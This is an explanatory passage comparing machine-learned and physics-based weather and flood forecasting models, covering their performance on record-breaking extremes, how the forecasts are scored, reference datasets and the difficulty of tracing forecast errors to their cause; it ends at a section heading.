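Few groups can afford to retrain a model 25 times. Leaving certain events out of the training data from the start would be cheaper. *More extreme weather is coming* (Nath, 2026) describes a proposal from a group at the University of Oxford to reserve a set of "iconic" extremes from around the world for testing only. Gizmodo's *AI Is Changing the Way We Predict the Weather* calls the proposal AI Retraining Without Iconic Events (AIRWIE). Nath's examples are Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012, and the storm that crossed southern England in October 1987.

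An event would qualify if it broke a record or was highly unusual, for instance in its rainfall, wind or track, regardless of how well anyone forecast it. This rule is sensible because a list of notorious forecasting failures would favour whichever kind of model had not made them.

A common list of withheld storms would let a weather service compare models on storms that none of them had trained on. The severity of the test depends on what stays in the training data. Withholding Sandy but keeping every other hurricane tests a model on an unfamiliar storm but not on an unfamiliar strength. The Full networks in the cyclone experiment did fairly well on that kind of test. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) applies a stricter test to a program that generates artificial rainstorms. Its developers drew a boundary through the combinations of duration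 and peak intensity and withheld all 96 storm windows beyond it, including Hurricane Harvey. They point out that a random split would put equally extreme storms in both the training and test data.

One drawback of AIRWIE is that it withholds some of the most instructive events in the record, which a service would want its working model to train on. The service could test one version without them and then operate a second version trained on everything, but the test result would strictly apply only to the first. The list of withheld events would also have to be short. By the rule of three, a model that correctly forecast all the storms on a list of 20 could still have a miss rate of about 15%. And once the list is public, developers can choose among designs by how well they do on it, even if they never train on the storms.

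Nath also wants forecasting systems to alert human experts when the weather departs far from the training data. Such an alert would have been useful with the noTC networks, but a simple check of each pressure against the range in the global training data would not have flagged Lee, because storms outside the tropics had pressures just as low. The alert has to detect unusual combinations, such as a very low pressure in the tropics.

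### River models with a built-in ceiling

With river flow, the limit on some learned models is a matter of arithmetic. Many of them use a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads the weather one day at a time and carries a set of memory cells forward. This suits rivers, because snow and soil hold water for weeks. Each cell puts out a number h between −1 and 1, and in the usual design the forecast flow is a weighted sum of these numbers:

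flow = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Training fixes b and the weights w, and each h stays between −1 and 1, so the forecast flow can never exceed b plus the sum of the weights' absolute values. For example, a hypothetical network with 64 cells, weights that average 1 in absolute value, and b equal to 5 could never forecast more than 69 mm of water per day over the whole catchment, whether 100 or 500 mm of rain falls. A physical river model has no such ceiling, because it turns extra rain into extra flow once the soil is full.

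In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) calculated the highest flow that an LSTM trained on 196 Swiss catchments could predict, then gave the network artificial rainstorms of increasing intensity. The calculated limit was 73 mm a day, although the training data included a flow of 183 mm a day, so the network could not reproduce the largest floods it was trained on. A likely reason is that training minimises the average error, to which a few extreme days contribute little.

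An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) trained LSTMs on American rivers using only years in which the highest flow was of a size expected at least once every five years or so, then tested them on the years with bigger floods. They compared the LSTMs with the Sacramento model, a simplified account of water moving through soil, and the US National Water Model, which represents the physical processes in more detail. The LSTMs remained relatively accurate on extreme floods compared with both, even when their training data contained none.

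The two results are compatible because the experiments differed in how far they went beyond the training data. A flood slightly above the five-year level is not very extreme. Frame and colleagues also trained one network on many rivers together, so a flood withheld from one river could be of ordinary size for another river still in the training data. The network could learn from those other rivers, much as weather models can learn from cyclones in other oceans. The Swiss experiment used rain heavier than any in the record, so the model had no comparable examples to learn from.

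Physical constraints have had mixed results. Frame and colleagues tested a version of the LSTM that had to conserve the mass of water, and it did worse on extreme floods than the ordinary version. Conservation of mass is correct, but the rainfall data contain errors. If the gauges miss part of a cloudburst, an ordinary LSTM can learn to compensate, while a network that conserves mass cannot add the missing water.

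A looser combination did better. In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation to extreme events*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) tested hybrid models that combine a neural network with a simple process-based river model. The hybrids performed about as well as an LSTM in most cases. In the most extreme cases, their errors were slightly lower and they could produce higher peaks.

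For a flood service, this weakness is easier to manage than the one in the cyclone experiment, because anyone with the model's weights can calculate the ceiling before a flood. The service can compare the ceiling with the largest flood the river could plausibly produce, and switch to the physical model when the learned forecast approaches the ceiling.

### Forecasts that run backwards

Other researchers keep the training data unchanged and look for behaviour that the real atmosphere could not show. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) first examined how small errors grow.

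Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 1. A forecast that starts with an error of 1/8 lasts three days, and one that starts with 1/64 lasts six. Each halving of the initial error adds another day, without limit. As far as anyone can tell from theory and physical models, very small errors in the real atmosphere grow much faster than larger ones, because they begin in small, quick motions such as those in clouds and spread to whole weather systems. Each further halving then adds less time, and forecasts have a limit however good the observations are, which is the butterfly effect in its strict sense.

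Physical models reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared ensembles started from perturbations of different sizes. In ICON, a physical weather model, the smallest perturbations grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. The learned models were still chaotic, but small perturbations grew at the same steady rate as large ones, as in the invented example.

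The researchers then trained networks to predict the past by swapping input and output in the training pairs. A network trained on ERA5 "forecast" the past with useful skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for its counterpart that ran forwards. Predicting the past should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase detail from the atmosphere, and a physical model run backwards magnifies every tiny error until the calculation breaks down.

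Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both oddities to training data that lack most of the small, fast motion, because ERA5's grid is coarse and the networks train on states that are hours apart. They tested this explanation with Lorenz 96, a small set of equations often used as a toy atmosphere, using 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained networks of identical design on different amounts of detail. Networks trained on only the slow variables at long intervals behaved like the weather models, with good forecasts, workable backcasts and no butterfly effect. When networks were trained on all the variables at the shortest interval, backcasts blew up and small errors grew rapidly, as they should, but forecasts of the slow variables became about seven times worse.

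Something similar happened in Pangu-Weather, an established learned model with separate versions for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The 1-hour version showed something close to the effect and gave useful forecasts for 2.0 days. This alone would be weak evidence, because the 1-hour version reuses its own output 24 times as often and can accumulate errors. The explanation is more convincing because, in the toy atmosphere, shortening the step did not bring back the butterfly effect as long as the fast variables were missing from the training data.

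Learned models seem to forecast large-scale weather a few days ahead so well partly because of the physics they are missing. The missing physics affects the spread of a working ensemble less than one might fear, since learned and physical models behaved alike when the starting perturbations were large. But a learned model would mislead a centre that used it to estimate how much a better observing network could extend its forecasts, because it would show gains that the atmosphere may not allow. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the missing small scales also explain the trouble with gray swans, but leave the question open. They also warn that much of the theory of error growth comes from physical models, so a learned model that differs from them is not necessarily wrong.

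The study supports one assumption behind keeping a physical backup. Small errors in the shared analysis grow differently in the two kinds of model, so a flaw in the starting state does not necessarily lead both to the same wrong forecast. It is not yet known whether this difference is large enough to matter when a warning depends on it.

### Correcting one variable and watching the others

In the atmosphere, temperature, pressure and wind constrain one another. Warm air takes up more room than cold air, so a warm column is taller. Differences in height between columns create differences in pressure, which drive the wind. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (Diggikar, Halem and Raman, 2026) tests whether learned models reproduce these relationships, using an idea that the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues tried on a physical model in 1969.

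Four learned models ran freely for 30 days, long enough for their forecasts to lose all resemblance to the actual weather. For the next 30 days, the researchers replaced each model's temperatures every six hours with the correct values from a reanalysis and changed nothing else. If a model has learned how the variables depend on one another, its winds and pressures should also move towards the truth. Other runs supplied the correct winds, or the correct heights of the pressure surfaces, instead of temperatures.

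Three of the models responded much as physics would suggest. Inserting correct temperatures reduced the error in west–east wind by 42% in Prithvi WxC, 39% in Aurora and 18% in FourCastNet V2 (a later design than the one in the cyclone experiment). Inserting correct winds had a stronger effect, reducing the temperature error by 55% to 71%. Random errors of a realistic size in the inserted data made little difference.

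GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, did much worse, especially near the equator. At 14° north, inserting correct temperatures more than doubled its error in the height of the pressure surface in the middle of the atmosphere. When Diggikar and colleagues inserted temperatures at all 37 of the model's levels, the run became unstable and produced a wind of nearly 1,900 metres per second high above the South Pole, more than five times the speed of sound. Leaving out the top 11 levels prevented the instability, but its cause remains uncertain.

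A network could pass this test by learning which temperatures and winds usually occur together, without learning any physics. It is hard to tell learned patterns from learned physics in ordinary weather. The difference would show in extreme weather, which this study did not examine. FourCastNet's failure near the centres of cyclones suggests that a model can get the broad relation between pressure and wind right but still get it wrong where the wind is most dangerous.

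Diggikar and colleagues also made only one run per model and experiment, all from February 2023, so small differences in the ranking mean little. GraphCast's weakness in the tropics is harder to dismiss because it recurs across several variables. It is relevant to NOAA, whose learned system is a retrained version of GraphCast, but only repeating the test on NOAA's version could show whether it has the same weakness.

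The ability to spread a correction from one variable to the rest would matter most if a centre lost its physical system and wanted a learned model to produce the analysis instead. Data assimilation depends on this step, because satellite measurements of temperature have to improve the estimate of the wind as well. Diggikar and colleagues inserted complete global fields, whereas such a centre would have only scattered observations.

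## Which models forecast record-breaking weather better

The experiment with withheld cyclones showed how a learned model can fail beyond its training data, but it did not include a physical model for comparison. Other researchers have scored both kinds of model on real record-breaking weather, and their results help show whether a physical model is worth keeping.

Zhang and colleagues argued in April 2026 that physical models forecast record-breaking weather better than AI models. Studies in June and October reached the opposite conclusion, at least for temperature. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers scored the forecasts and which dataset they compared them against.

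### The records of 2018 and 2020

Zhang and colleagues started with ERA5 data for 1979–2017, the years on which most of their learned models had trained. For each of 244,450 land grid squares and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind. They counted any value beyond these limits in 2018 or 2020 as a record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one grid square at one time, so there were far fewer separate weather events than records, because a single heatwave, such as the one in Siberia in early 2020, produces many records.

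The researchers compared HRES with the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. Over all days of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three had smaller wind errors. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES was better at almost all lead times, with a clearer advantage in the first few days than after day five. The result was the same for the 2018 records. The set-up slightly favoured the learned models, because the ERA5 states they started from use observations made up to nine hours after the starting time, against three hours for HRES.

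The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Their heat forecasts were too cool and their cold forecasts too warm, as if the predictions had a soft limit near the old record. HRES's error for cold hardly changed with the margin, and its heat and wind forecasts were only slightly too low. The learned models also predicted too few records, while HRES predicted about the right number.

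Zhang and colleagues found that when one learned model predicted a record, the others tended to predict it too, and they took this as a sign that the models make errors on the same events. This correlation is weak evidence, because accurate forecasts also agree, and the shared direction of the models' errors is better evidence. If all three models forecast poorly when records are broken by a large margin, a second learned model of the same type would be a poor backup for the first.

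The models' global training data probably already included weather as extreme as many of these local records. This test is therefore easier than the one with withheld cyclones, and a general failure on it would be more worrying.

### Why an average looks bad on record days

Each of the learned models in this comparison issues a single forecast, and training on squared error pushes that forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that today's weather leaves a 10% chance of 40 °C on Thursday and a 90% chance of 34 °C, and that the old record is 39 °C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is

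0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 34 = 34.6 °C

When the record is broken, this forecast is 5.4 °C too low, even though the model has learned the odds perfectly. If the hot outcome were 42 °C instead of 40 °C, the average would rise only to 34.8 °C and the error on record days would grow to 7.2 °C. An error that grows with the margin by which the record is broken therefore does not prove that a model cannot extrapolate.

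Scoring only the record days also rewards bad forecasts. A forecaster who predicted 40 °C every time in this situation would have no error on record days but would be wrong by six degrees on the other nine days in ten. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes how forecasters who expect a review only after a catastrophe have an incentive to exaggerate the chance of one.

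All the later studies raise this objection to the April result. It is correct, but it explains less than it seems to. A physical model with the same information about Thursday might simulate one possible outcome, 40 °C one time in ten and 34 °C otherwise, but it cannot predict which will occur. The table compares this model's forecast with the other two, giving the typical error as the root mean square error in degrees.

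| Forecast | Average error on record days | Typical error on record days | Typical error on all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 34.6 °C | −5.4 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Always 40 °C | 0 | 0 | 5.7 |
| One simulated outcome with the right odds | −5.4 | 5.7 | 2.5 |

On record days, the single simulation is on average just as far below the truth as the averaged forecast, and its typical error is slightly larger. Averaging explains why the learned models predicted too few records, since an averaged forecast of 34.6 °C never reaches 39 °C, while the simulation reaches it with the right frequency. But the lack of averaging can't by itself explain why HRES had smaller errors on record days. Either HRES was based on better information about those days, or it runs more extreme than it should, or something else in the scoring favoured it. Averaging alone also fits poorly with how the advantage of HRES changed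 with lead time. The range of possible outcomes widens with lead time, so averaging should do the most harm in longer forecasts, yet HRES had its largest advantage in short ones.

Zhang and colleagues knew of the dilemma and made two checks. In one, they scored only the cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. Exaggerating would not improve a model's score on this test, because false alarms count, and HRES still did better than GraphCast. But the sample was much smaller, and it excluded every record that either model missed, which are the cases for which a weather service keeps a backup.

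In the other check, they shifted each model's forecasts up or down by a range of amounts and counted hits and false alarms at each setting. These shifts can compensate for muted forecasts. When the models caught the same share of records, a larger share of the records predicted by HRES came true than of those predicted by the other models. The check answers the averaging argument fairly well, but it doesn't address the choice of reference data, which turned out to matter a great deal.

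### Scores that count the days without a record

Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probabilities they believe. The simplest proper score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In the Thursday example, a forecaster who gives the record a 10% chance scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 when it falls and 0.1² = 0.01 when it doesn't, which averages 0.09 if the record falls 10% of the time. Always predicting the record with certainty would average 0.9, while always ruling it out would average 0.1. Because that last score is only slightly worse than the 10% forecast's, comparisons on rare events need very large samples.

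A related score, the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score, adds up the Brier scores for every temperature threshold above the old record. It therefore measures how well a forecast predicts both the chance of breaking the record and the margin.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, used this second score to measure how much information about extremes the single forecasts contain. A forecast of 34.6 °C can be a useful warning if 40 °C sometimes follows it and never follows a forecast of 32 °C. So for the same four models in 2020, they turned each forecast into a set of probabilities based on what had followed similar forecasts at the same place, assuming only that higher forecasts mean higher outcomes. GraphCast now did better than HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time,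 including records of air pressure and daily rainfall.

A service could not have obtained these results at the time, because the conversion used outcomes from the same year the researchers scored it on. The results are therefore an upper limit on performance. Biegert and colleagues also point out that a conversion fitted to earlier years can only assign probability to values that have already occurred. It would put the chance of a new record at zero for every model. Their result is good evidence that learned forecasts rank days well from safe to dangerous, but a warning service would still need another method to turn that ranking into the chance of a record.

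They also summarise a follow-up on the records of 2022, in which every model started from the same analysis and was checked against it. On record days alone, HRES scored best. With the proper score, it was best at short lead times but not consistently at longer ones. The learned models' errors were mainly misses, while those of HRES were mainly false alarms. This supports the suspicion that HRES does better on record days partly because it forecasts extremes more readily.

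For a warning service, the type of error a model makes can matter more than its ranking. The town in the earlier example, which should act on a 2% chance of flood, loses far more from a miss than from a false alarm, so the model with the worse score might serve it better.

### Ensembles and the heat records of 2022

The problem with averages largely disappears when both systems issue ensembles, because an ensemble can put a few members at 40 °C and the rest at 34 °C. Zhang and colleagues expected learned ensembles to have similar trouble with records, because those ensembles train on the same history. In June, *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026) reported that the group had begun to test this.

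Another group, Jakob Wessel and colleagues, published such a test in October and found the opposite for heat. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* compares ECMWF's 50-member physical ensemble with two learned ensembles from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2. The forecasts cover land temperatures in 2022, up to five days ahead.

Most services don't issue raw model output, so Wessel and colleagues also tested a post-processed version of the physical ensemble. For each grid square and lead time, they calculated

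corrected mean = a + b × ensemble mean + a seasonal term

corrected variance = c + d × ensemble variance

and fitted the constants to the forecasts of 2018 and 2019. In the table, the first column gives the range over all lead times, and the other two refer to forecasts three days ahead.

| Ensemble | Heat records above every member | Records forecast per 100 that occurred | Brier score for records, compared with the raw IFS |
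|---|---|---|---|
| IFS, raw | 39–45% | 68 | – |
| IFS, post-processed | 9–16% | 139 | 14% better |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 105 | 21% better |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 103 | 24% better |

The raw physical ensemble did badly because its members were too close together, and the observed temperature was above all of them far more often than below all of them. In London on 19 July 2022, for example, every physical member was too cool in the forecasts made 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the learned ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, had members near the observed temperature.

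The first column counts missed records, which again includes only record days, so it needs to be read with the second. Post-processing reduced the misses to the level of the learned ensembles, but partly because it produced forecasts of about 40% too many records. On the Brier score, which penalises this over-forecasting, the post-processed forecasts rank between the raw and the learned ones.

A service that had to fall back from WeatherNext 2 to the raw physical ensemble would go from missing about one heat record in eight to missing about four in ten. If it switched to the post-processed ensemble instead, it would miss hardly any more records than with WeatherNext 2, but it would issue more false alarms. The post-processing needs only a few constants per grid square and two years of past forecasts, but its benefit varies by region. Over Africa, it improved the Brier score for records by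 only 2–3%.

Wessel and colleagues give only separate miss rates for heat records, 42% for the physical ensemble and 13% for the learned one, so the rates don't show how often both miss the same record. Both would miss about 5% of records if their misses were independent, but 13% if the physical ensemble missed every record that the learned one missed.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four learned ensembles on the same year, with a coarser grid, forecasts up to ten days ahead, and cold and wind as well as heat. It also raised the threshold beyond the old record in steps, each equal to the usual year-to-year variation of that month's extreme at that place. Learned models that could not extrapolate should do worse with each step. For heat two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physical ensemble at the old record and 55–62%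 better two steps beyond it.

Most of this improvement came from days when no record was broken. With the old record as the threshold, those days accounted for 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain, and on record days alone its forecasts were 3% worse than the physical ensemble's. Having fewer false alarms is useful, but it does not reduce the missed events that a backup is supposed to catch. Only 28 cases of heat exceeded the highest threshold, each a single grid square at a single time, and several may belong to the same heatwave.

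The evidence from cold records is more convincing in this respect. In a comparison of 203 cases two steps beyond the old record, all four learned ensembles had smaller errors than the physical ensemble on the records themselves, and WeatherNext 2's errors were roughly half the physical ensemble's.

These results do not extend to every ensemble made with a learned model. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) ran three single-forecast models, each from 50 slightly disturbed starting states. Their tests included the heatwave in China and the floods in Pakistan in August 2022. The disturbances narrowed the gap to ECMWF's physical ensemble, but it still did better, as did AIFS ENS, a learned model that ECMWF trained to produce probabilities. The choice of model mattered more than the method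 of disturbing the starting states. A small service that wants a cheap learned ensemble would do better to run a model trained to produce probabilities.

### Two datasets, two sets of records

The two October studies seem to contradict each other. The physical ensemble forecast too few heat records in the first study but too many in the second, including more than eight times too many of those furthest beyond the old limit. The studies' different thresholds may explain some of this, but Wessel and colleagues also checked forecasts mainly against ECMWF's operational analysis, which has a grid of about 9 km, while Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5, which has a grid of about 31 km.

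ERA5 and the operational analysis are both estimates, and they often disagree about whether a record was broken. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the operational analysis. Only 317,268 appeared in both, though many of the others were close to one another in place and time. Much of the difference comes from mountains and coasts, which the operational analysis represents better because its grid is finer.

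A learned model reproduces the characteristics of its training dataset, so the choice of reference can determine which model scores best. WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, whose final training used the operational analysis, clearly beat the physical ensemble when that analysis was the reference. Against ERA5 they were about level with the ensemble, with better Brier scores for records at noon UTC and worse ones at midnight. On the records of 2020, an older version of WeatherGen trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the physical ensemble when ERA5 was the reference, but did worst of all the models against the operational analysis.

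The same problem affects the April study. Zhang and colleagues checked the learned models against ERA5 but checked HRES against its own operational analysis. This common practice is meant to avoid penalising a model for small systematic differences between the datasets. They also compared the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with HRES using only the operational analysis, and HRES did better there too. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test for 2020 on a coarser grid and switched the references one at a time. For the heat and cold records in ERA5, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES when the forecasts were checked against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when they were checked against the operational analysis.

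The two comparisons used the same forecasts and events, so the temperature part of the April result depends on the choice of reference. The wind part is more robust, because HRES had smaller errors on days with record winds under every combination of references and at every lead time tested.

Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, which is a more independent test. Both analyses use these readings, but neither learned ensemble was trained on them directly. For station records, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 10% better than the raw physical ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better at the same lead times. These results are the best evidence that the learned ensembles' advantage in heat is real.

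But 50–52% of the station records were higher than every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physical ensemble. A forecast for a grid square can't reproduce a thermometer reading in one valley, so any of these systems would need local correction before a weather service relied on it to warn a town.

The evidence for learned ensembles in record heat is therefore fairly strong, but it comes from one year. ECMWF has made the grid of its physical ensemble finer since 2022, so the results may be different today. Other hazards are much harder to test than temperature, which varies smoothly over large areas and gives researchers hundreds of thousands of cases.

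### Wind, cyclones and rain

For record winds, tropical cyclone intensity and record rain, the question is still open.

Three of the four learned ensembles that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested on the wind records of 2022 scored 16–19% better than the physical ensemble two days ahead, while the fourth, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse. Ten days ahead and two steps beyond the old record, only ArchesWeatherGen still scored better than the physical ensemble. On the days when a wind record fell, its two-day forecasts were 31% worse than the physical ensemble's, so its better overall score does not mean that it captured the record winds better. The study used a grid of roughly 170 km and two readings a day, so it leaves out the gusts that bring down trees.

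Averaging is probably more harmful for wind than for temperature. When the path of a narrow band of strong wind is uncertain, averaging its possible positions produces a broad band of moderate wind. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) reports this smoothing in forecasts from several national centres. The World Meteorological Organization project it describes collects ten-day forecasts from physical, learned and hybrid models, started every three days throughout 2024. So far 11 institutions have contributed. Each model can run twice, once from its own centre's analysis and once from ECMWF's, which helps separate the effect of the model from that of the starting state.

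By day ten, all the learned models had too little wind energy in features smaller than about 2,000 km. The China Meteorological Administration's model had the weakest small-scale winds. It also had the smallest temperature errors of any model after day seven, so a centre that chose its storm model by average temperature error would have picked it. The model achieved those small errors by smoothing out features it could not predict, and its forecasts resembled the average of an ensemble.

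Hybrid models avoid most of this loss. The Canadian and British weather services and ECMWF each contributed one that steers a physical model towards the large-scale pattern of a learned forecast and leaves the smaller features to the physical equations. These hybrids had nearly as much small-scale wind energy as ordinary physical models. Their temperature errors were only 0.1–0.2 °C larger than those of the learned forecasts that guided them, and part of the difference is the usual penalty for predicting a sharp feature in slightly the wrong place. A hybrid may be the best single forecast of a windstorm, but it would be a poor check on the learned model that steers it. The Canadian hybrid, for example, inherited its learned model's tendency to grow too cold as the forecast went on.

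All the physical models improved when they started from ECMWF's analysis, and the German weather service's model became as accurate as ECMWF's own in the temperature comparison. A national service with fewer resources could therefore keep a high-quality physical backup without matching ECMWF's whole system, but the backup would share its starting state with every other forecast that started from that analysis.

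The project's first results don't settle which models forecast cyclone intensity best. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues note that earlier work found learned models make tropical cyclones too weak, and they are collecting extra daily forecasts to study why the same models do well on tracks. In a May 2026 presentation, Zhang and colleagues described the same difference between track and intensity forecasts. They also pointed out that which models do better depends on the event. Learned models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave.

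*ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the parts of a forecast weather event fit together. It covers 820 heatwaves, cold spells, heavy rain events and landfalling tropical cyclones from 2022 to 2025. For each forecast, it compares physical quantities from a list of 25, such as the wind circling a cyclone's centre or the rate at which moisture gathers over a region, with their values in ERA5, and converts the differences into scores from 0 to 100. On tropical cyclones, six learned models scored between 54 and 62, and the US physical model, the Global Forecast System, scored 42. For the circulation near the centre, the learned model Aurora scored 87 and the physical model 63.

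This result does not show that learned models forecast a cyclone's real strength better, because ERA5's grid is too coarse to resolve the inner core and the strongest winds. A forecast that makes the storm too weak in the same way can score well. The learned models also had the advantage of starting from ERA5. When Wang and colleagues checked the physical model against its own analysis instead of ERA5, its cyclone score rose by more than 8 points, which closed a good part of the gap. The test also left out ECMWF's physical model, the stronger competitor, because the researchers had no continuous archive of its forecasts at the necessary resolution.

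The benchmark is more useful for choosing between learned models. For the cyclone Meari, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast had errors within 10% of each other on all 15 ordinary measures of wind, temperature, humidity and height, but their physical scores differed by 9.5 points. Across all the cyclones, Aurora was best at the circulation near the centre and GraphCast at the warmth of the core, so a forecasting service would have to decide which feature matters more for its warnings.

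The evidence is weakest for rain, although many flood warnings depend on rain forecasts. Zhang and colleagues left rain out because ERA5's rainfall has large regional errors. Biegert and colleagues found a favourable result for GraphCast, but they used ERA5's rainfall as the truth, so their result is subject to those errors. ExtremePhysBench measures the supply of moisture to a storm but not the rain that falls. Almeida and colleagues found that learned models captured extremes of temperature better than extremes of rain. Some individual forecasts have succeeded, such as GraphCast's forecast of the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024, but that event may have resembled storms from other regions in the model's training data. A fair comparison on record rain would need many such events and a dense network of gauges or radars to check the forecasts against.

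## Why a learned model's bad forecast is hard to trace to its cause

A weather service can learn how often each kind of model goes wrong by comparing the models over many storms and heatwaves. When two forecasts disagree on a given day, forecasters also want to know why one of them looks odd, because the reason may help them decide whether to ignore that forecast.

In *How can 2m temperature forecasts possibly go wrong?*, Hewson (2026), a scientist who evaluates ECMWF's forecasts, describes two cases of impossibly cold forecasts in which the search for the cause went very differently. In June 2019, on the day a new version of the IFS went into operation, its forecasts contained small patches where the air two metres up was as much as 10 °C colder than the ground beneath it. The patches appeared only where rain had recently fallen, which suggested a fault in the part of the model that divides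 each grid square into types of surface, such as bare soil and low vegetation. ECMWF found that the new version had changed the definition of one vegetation type, and reversing the change solved the problem.

The other case was a forecast for northern India in March 2026 by AIFS ENS, the learned ensemble. Two weeks into the run, one member predicted below-freezing temperatures in the late afternoon, in a place where the March record low is 5 °C. ECMWF found the case by chance and does not fully understand it. It has since replaced that version of the model, but Hewson says only that the new one "may not exhibit this behaviour".

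Hewson thinks modellers can usually find and eventually deal with the causes of errors in physical models, but that the stranger errors of learned models are harder to understand. This may be partly because ECMWF has had decades to build diagnostic tools for its physical model, the IFS.

### Three meanings of traceability

"Traceability" can mean a record of how a service made a forecast, the ability to reproduce it, or an explanation of why it went wrong. A service can keep the record and reproduce the forecast without being able to explain the error.

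A forecast's record consists of the data, model version and settings used to produce it. Legal logging duties mostly concern this record, and both physical and learned models can have one. ECMWF publishes a model card for AIFS Single 1.1, the single-forecast version introduced in July 2025, with a notebook for running it. For rainfall corrected by ecPoint, ECMWF stores a code with each ensemble member that identifies which correction was applied. Records can still have gaps. ECMWF made an emergency fix to the IFS's soil moisture on 14 May 2025 but didn't tell users until that summer (ECMWF, 2025). Until then, a user who noticed a change in the forecasts could not connect it with the fix.

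A forecasting service can also rerun a forecast from either a physical or a learned model, if it has kept the starting state and any random numbers that the ensemble used. Rerunning a learned model is much quicker, but AIFS starts from the IFS analysis, so reproducing its forecast from the original observations also means rerunning the physical system's data assimilation. If the rerun gives the same forecast, that rules out a damaged file or a faulty processor, but it doesn't explain the error, because a flawed network will produce the same wrong forecast every time.

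A causal explanation of a forecast identifies a factor that, if different, would have changed the forecast, and describes the steps linking the two. Investigators test the explanation by changing that factor and rerunning the model.

### Taking a physical forecast apart

A physical model calculates the effect of each process separately and adds them up. For the temperature of one grid square, in simplified form:

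change in temperature = transport by wind + radiation + turbulence + convection + condensation and evaporation

If a physical model's run saved how much each process changed the temperature, an investigator can see which one contributed most to a sudden drop. Suppose the air cools by 6 °C in an hour, with wind accounting for 0.5 °C, radiation for 1 °C and turbulence for 4.5 °C. The investigator would check turbulence first, but its formula may be working correctly with a bad ground temperature from another part of the model, where the error began.

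The division between terms is also partly a convention. When ECMWF revised its treatment of showers in May 2026, it moved a share of the rain and snow, usually 40%, from the convection scheme to the large-scale cloud scheme. "Convective rain" in the output now means something different, although real showers have not changed.

The next step is to change one scheme and rerun the forecast, which works well when a single scheme is at fault. In summer 2025, temperatures in the lowest layer of the IFS's atmosphere sometimes oscillated unrealistically, which Hewson attributes to several schemes interacting. ECMWF introduced a partial fix in May 2026 and is still working on the rest. The oscillations also occur in ERA6, so learned models trained on that reanalysis could pick up the physical model's fault.

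Other errors come from far away. Magnusson (2017), in *Diagnostic methods for understanding the origin of forecast errors*, investigated three extremely bad ECMWF forecasts from 2014 to 2016. He first traced the errors back using maps and ensemble sensitivity, which looks for early differences between ensemble members that go on to give different forecasts. He then confirmed the suspected source with relaxation experiments, which rerun the forecast while pulling one region towards the weather that occurred. If correcting the air over Canada greatly improves the forecast for Europe, the error probably passed through Canada. Magnusson traced the three errors to the tropical eastern Pacific, western and central Canada, and the western Atlantic.

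Relaxation, which reruns a forecast while nudging part of the model toward the observed weather, is impossible during an event because it requires the weather that the forecast was supposed to predict. Fully explaining an error can take years. In March 2016, forecasts for central Europe were about 5 °C too warm. According to the Bjerknes Centre, a Norwegian climate research institute, a 2018 paper traced the error to condensation in a stream of rising air within an Atlantic cyclone, which had amplified small errors until they spoiled the forecast for the whole continent.

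Sometimes forecasters can't trace a bad forecast to a single cause, even after searching the observations. On 12 June 2017 the IFS forecast for Córdoba was 3 °C too cool, and the humidity was even further off. ECMWF's user guide lists several possible reasons, including the effect of the city, the model's inability to reproduce very hot air close to the ground, and wrong soil moisture. Soil moisture is hard to check because there are few measurements of it. Data assimilation also adjusts the model's soil moisture to compensate for errors in air temperature and humidity, and in a dry season it can add a lot of water when no rain has fallen. Wet soil in the model may therefore be the result of a temperature error rather than its cause.

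### A network has no radiation term

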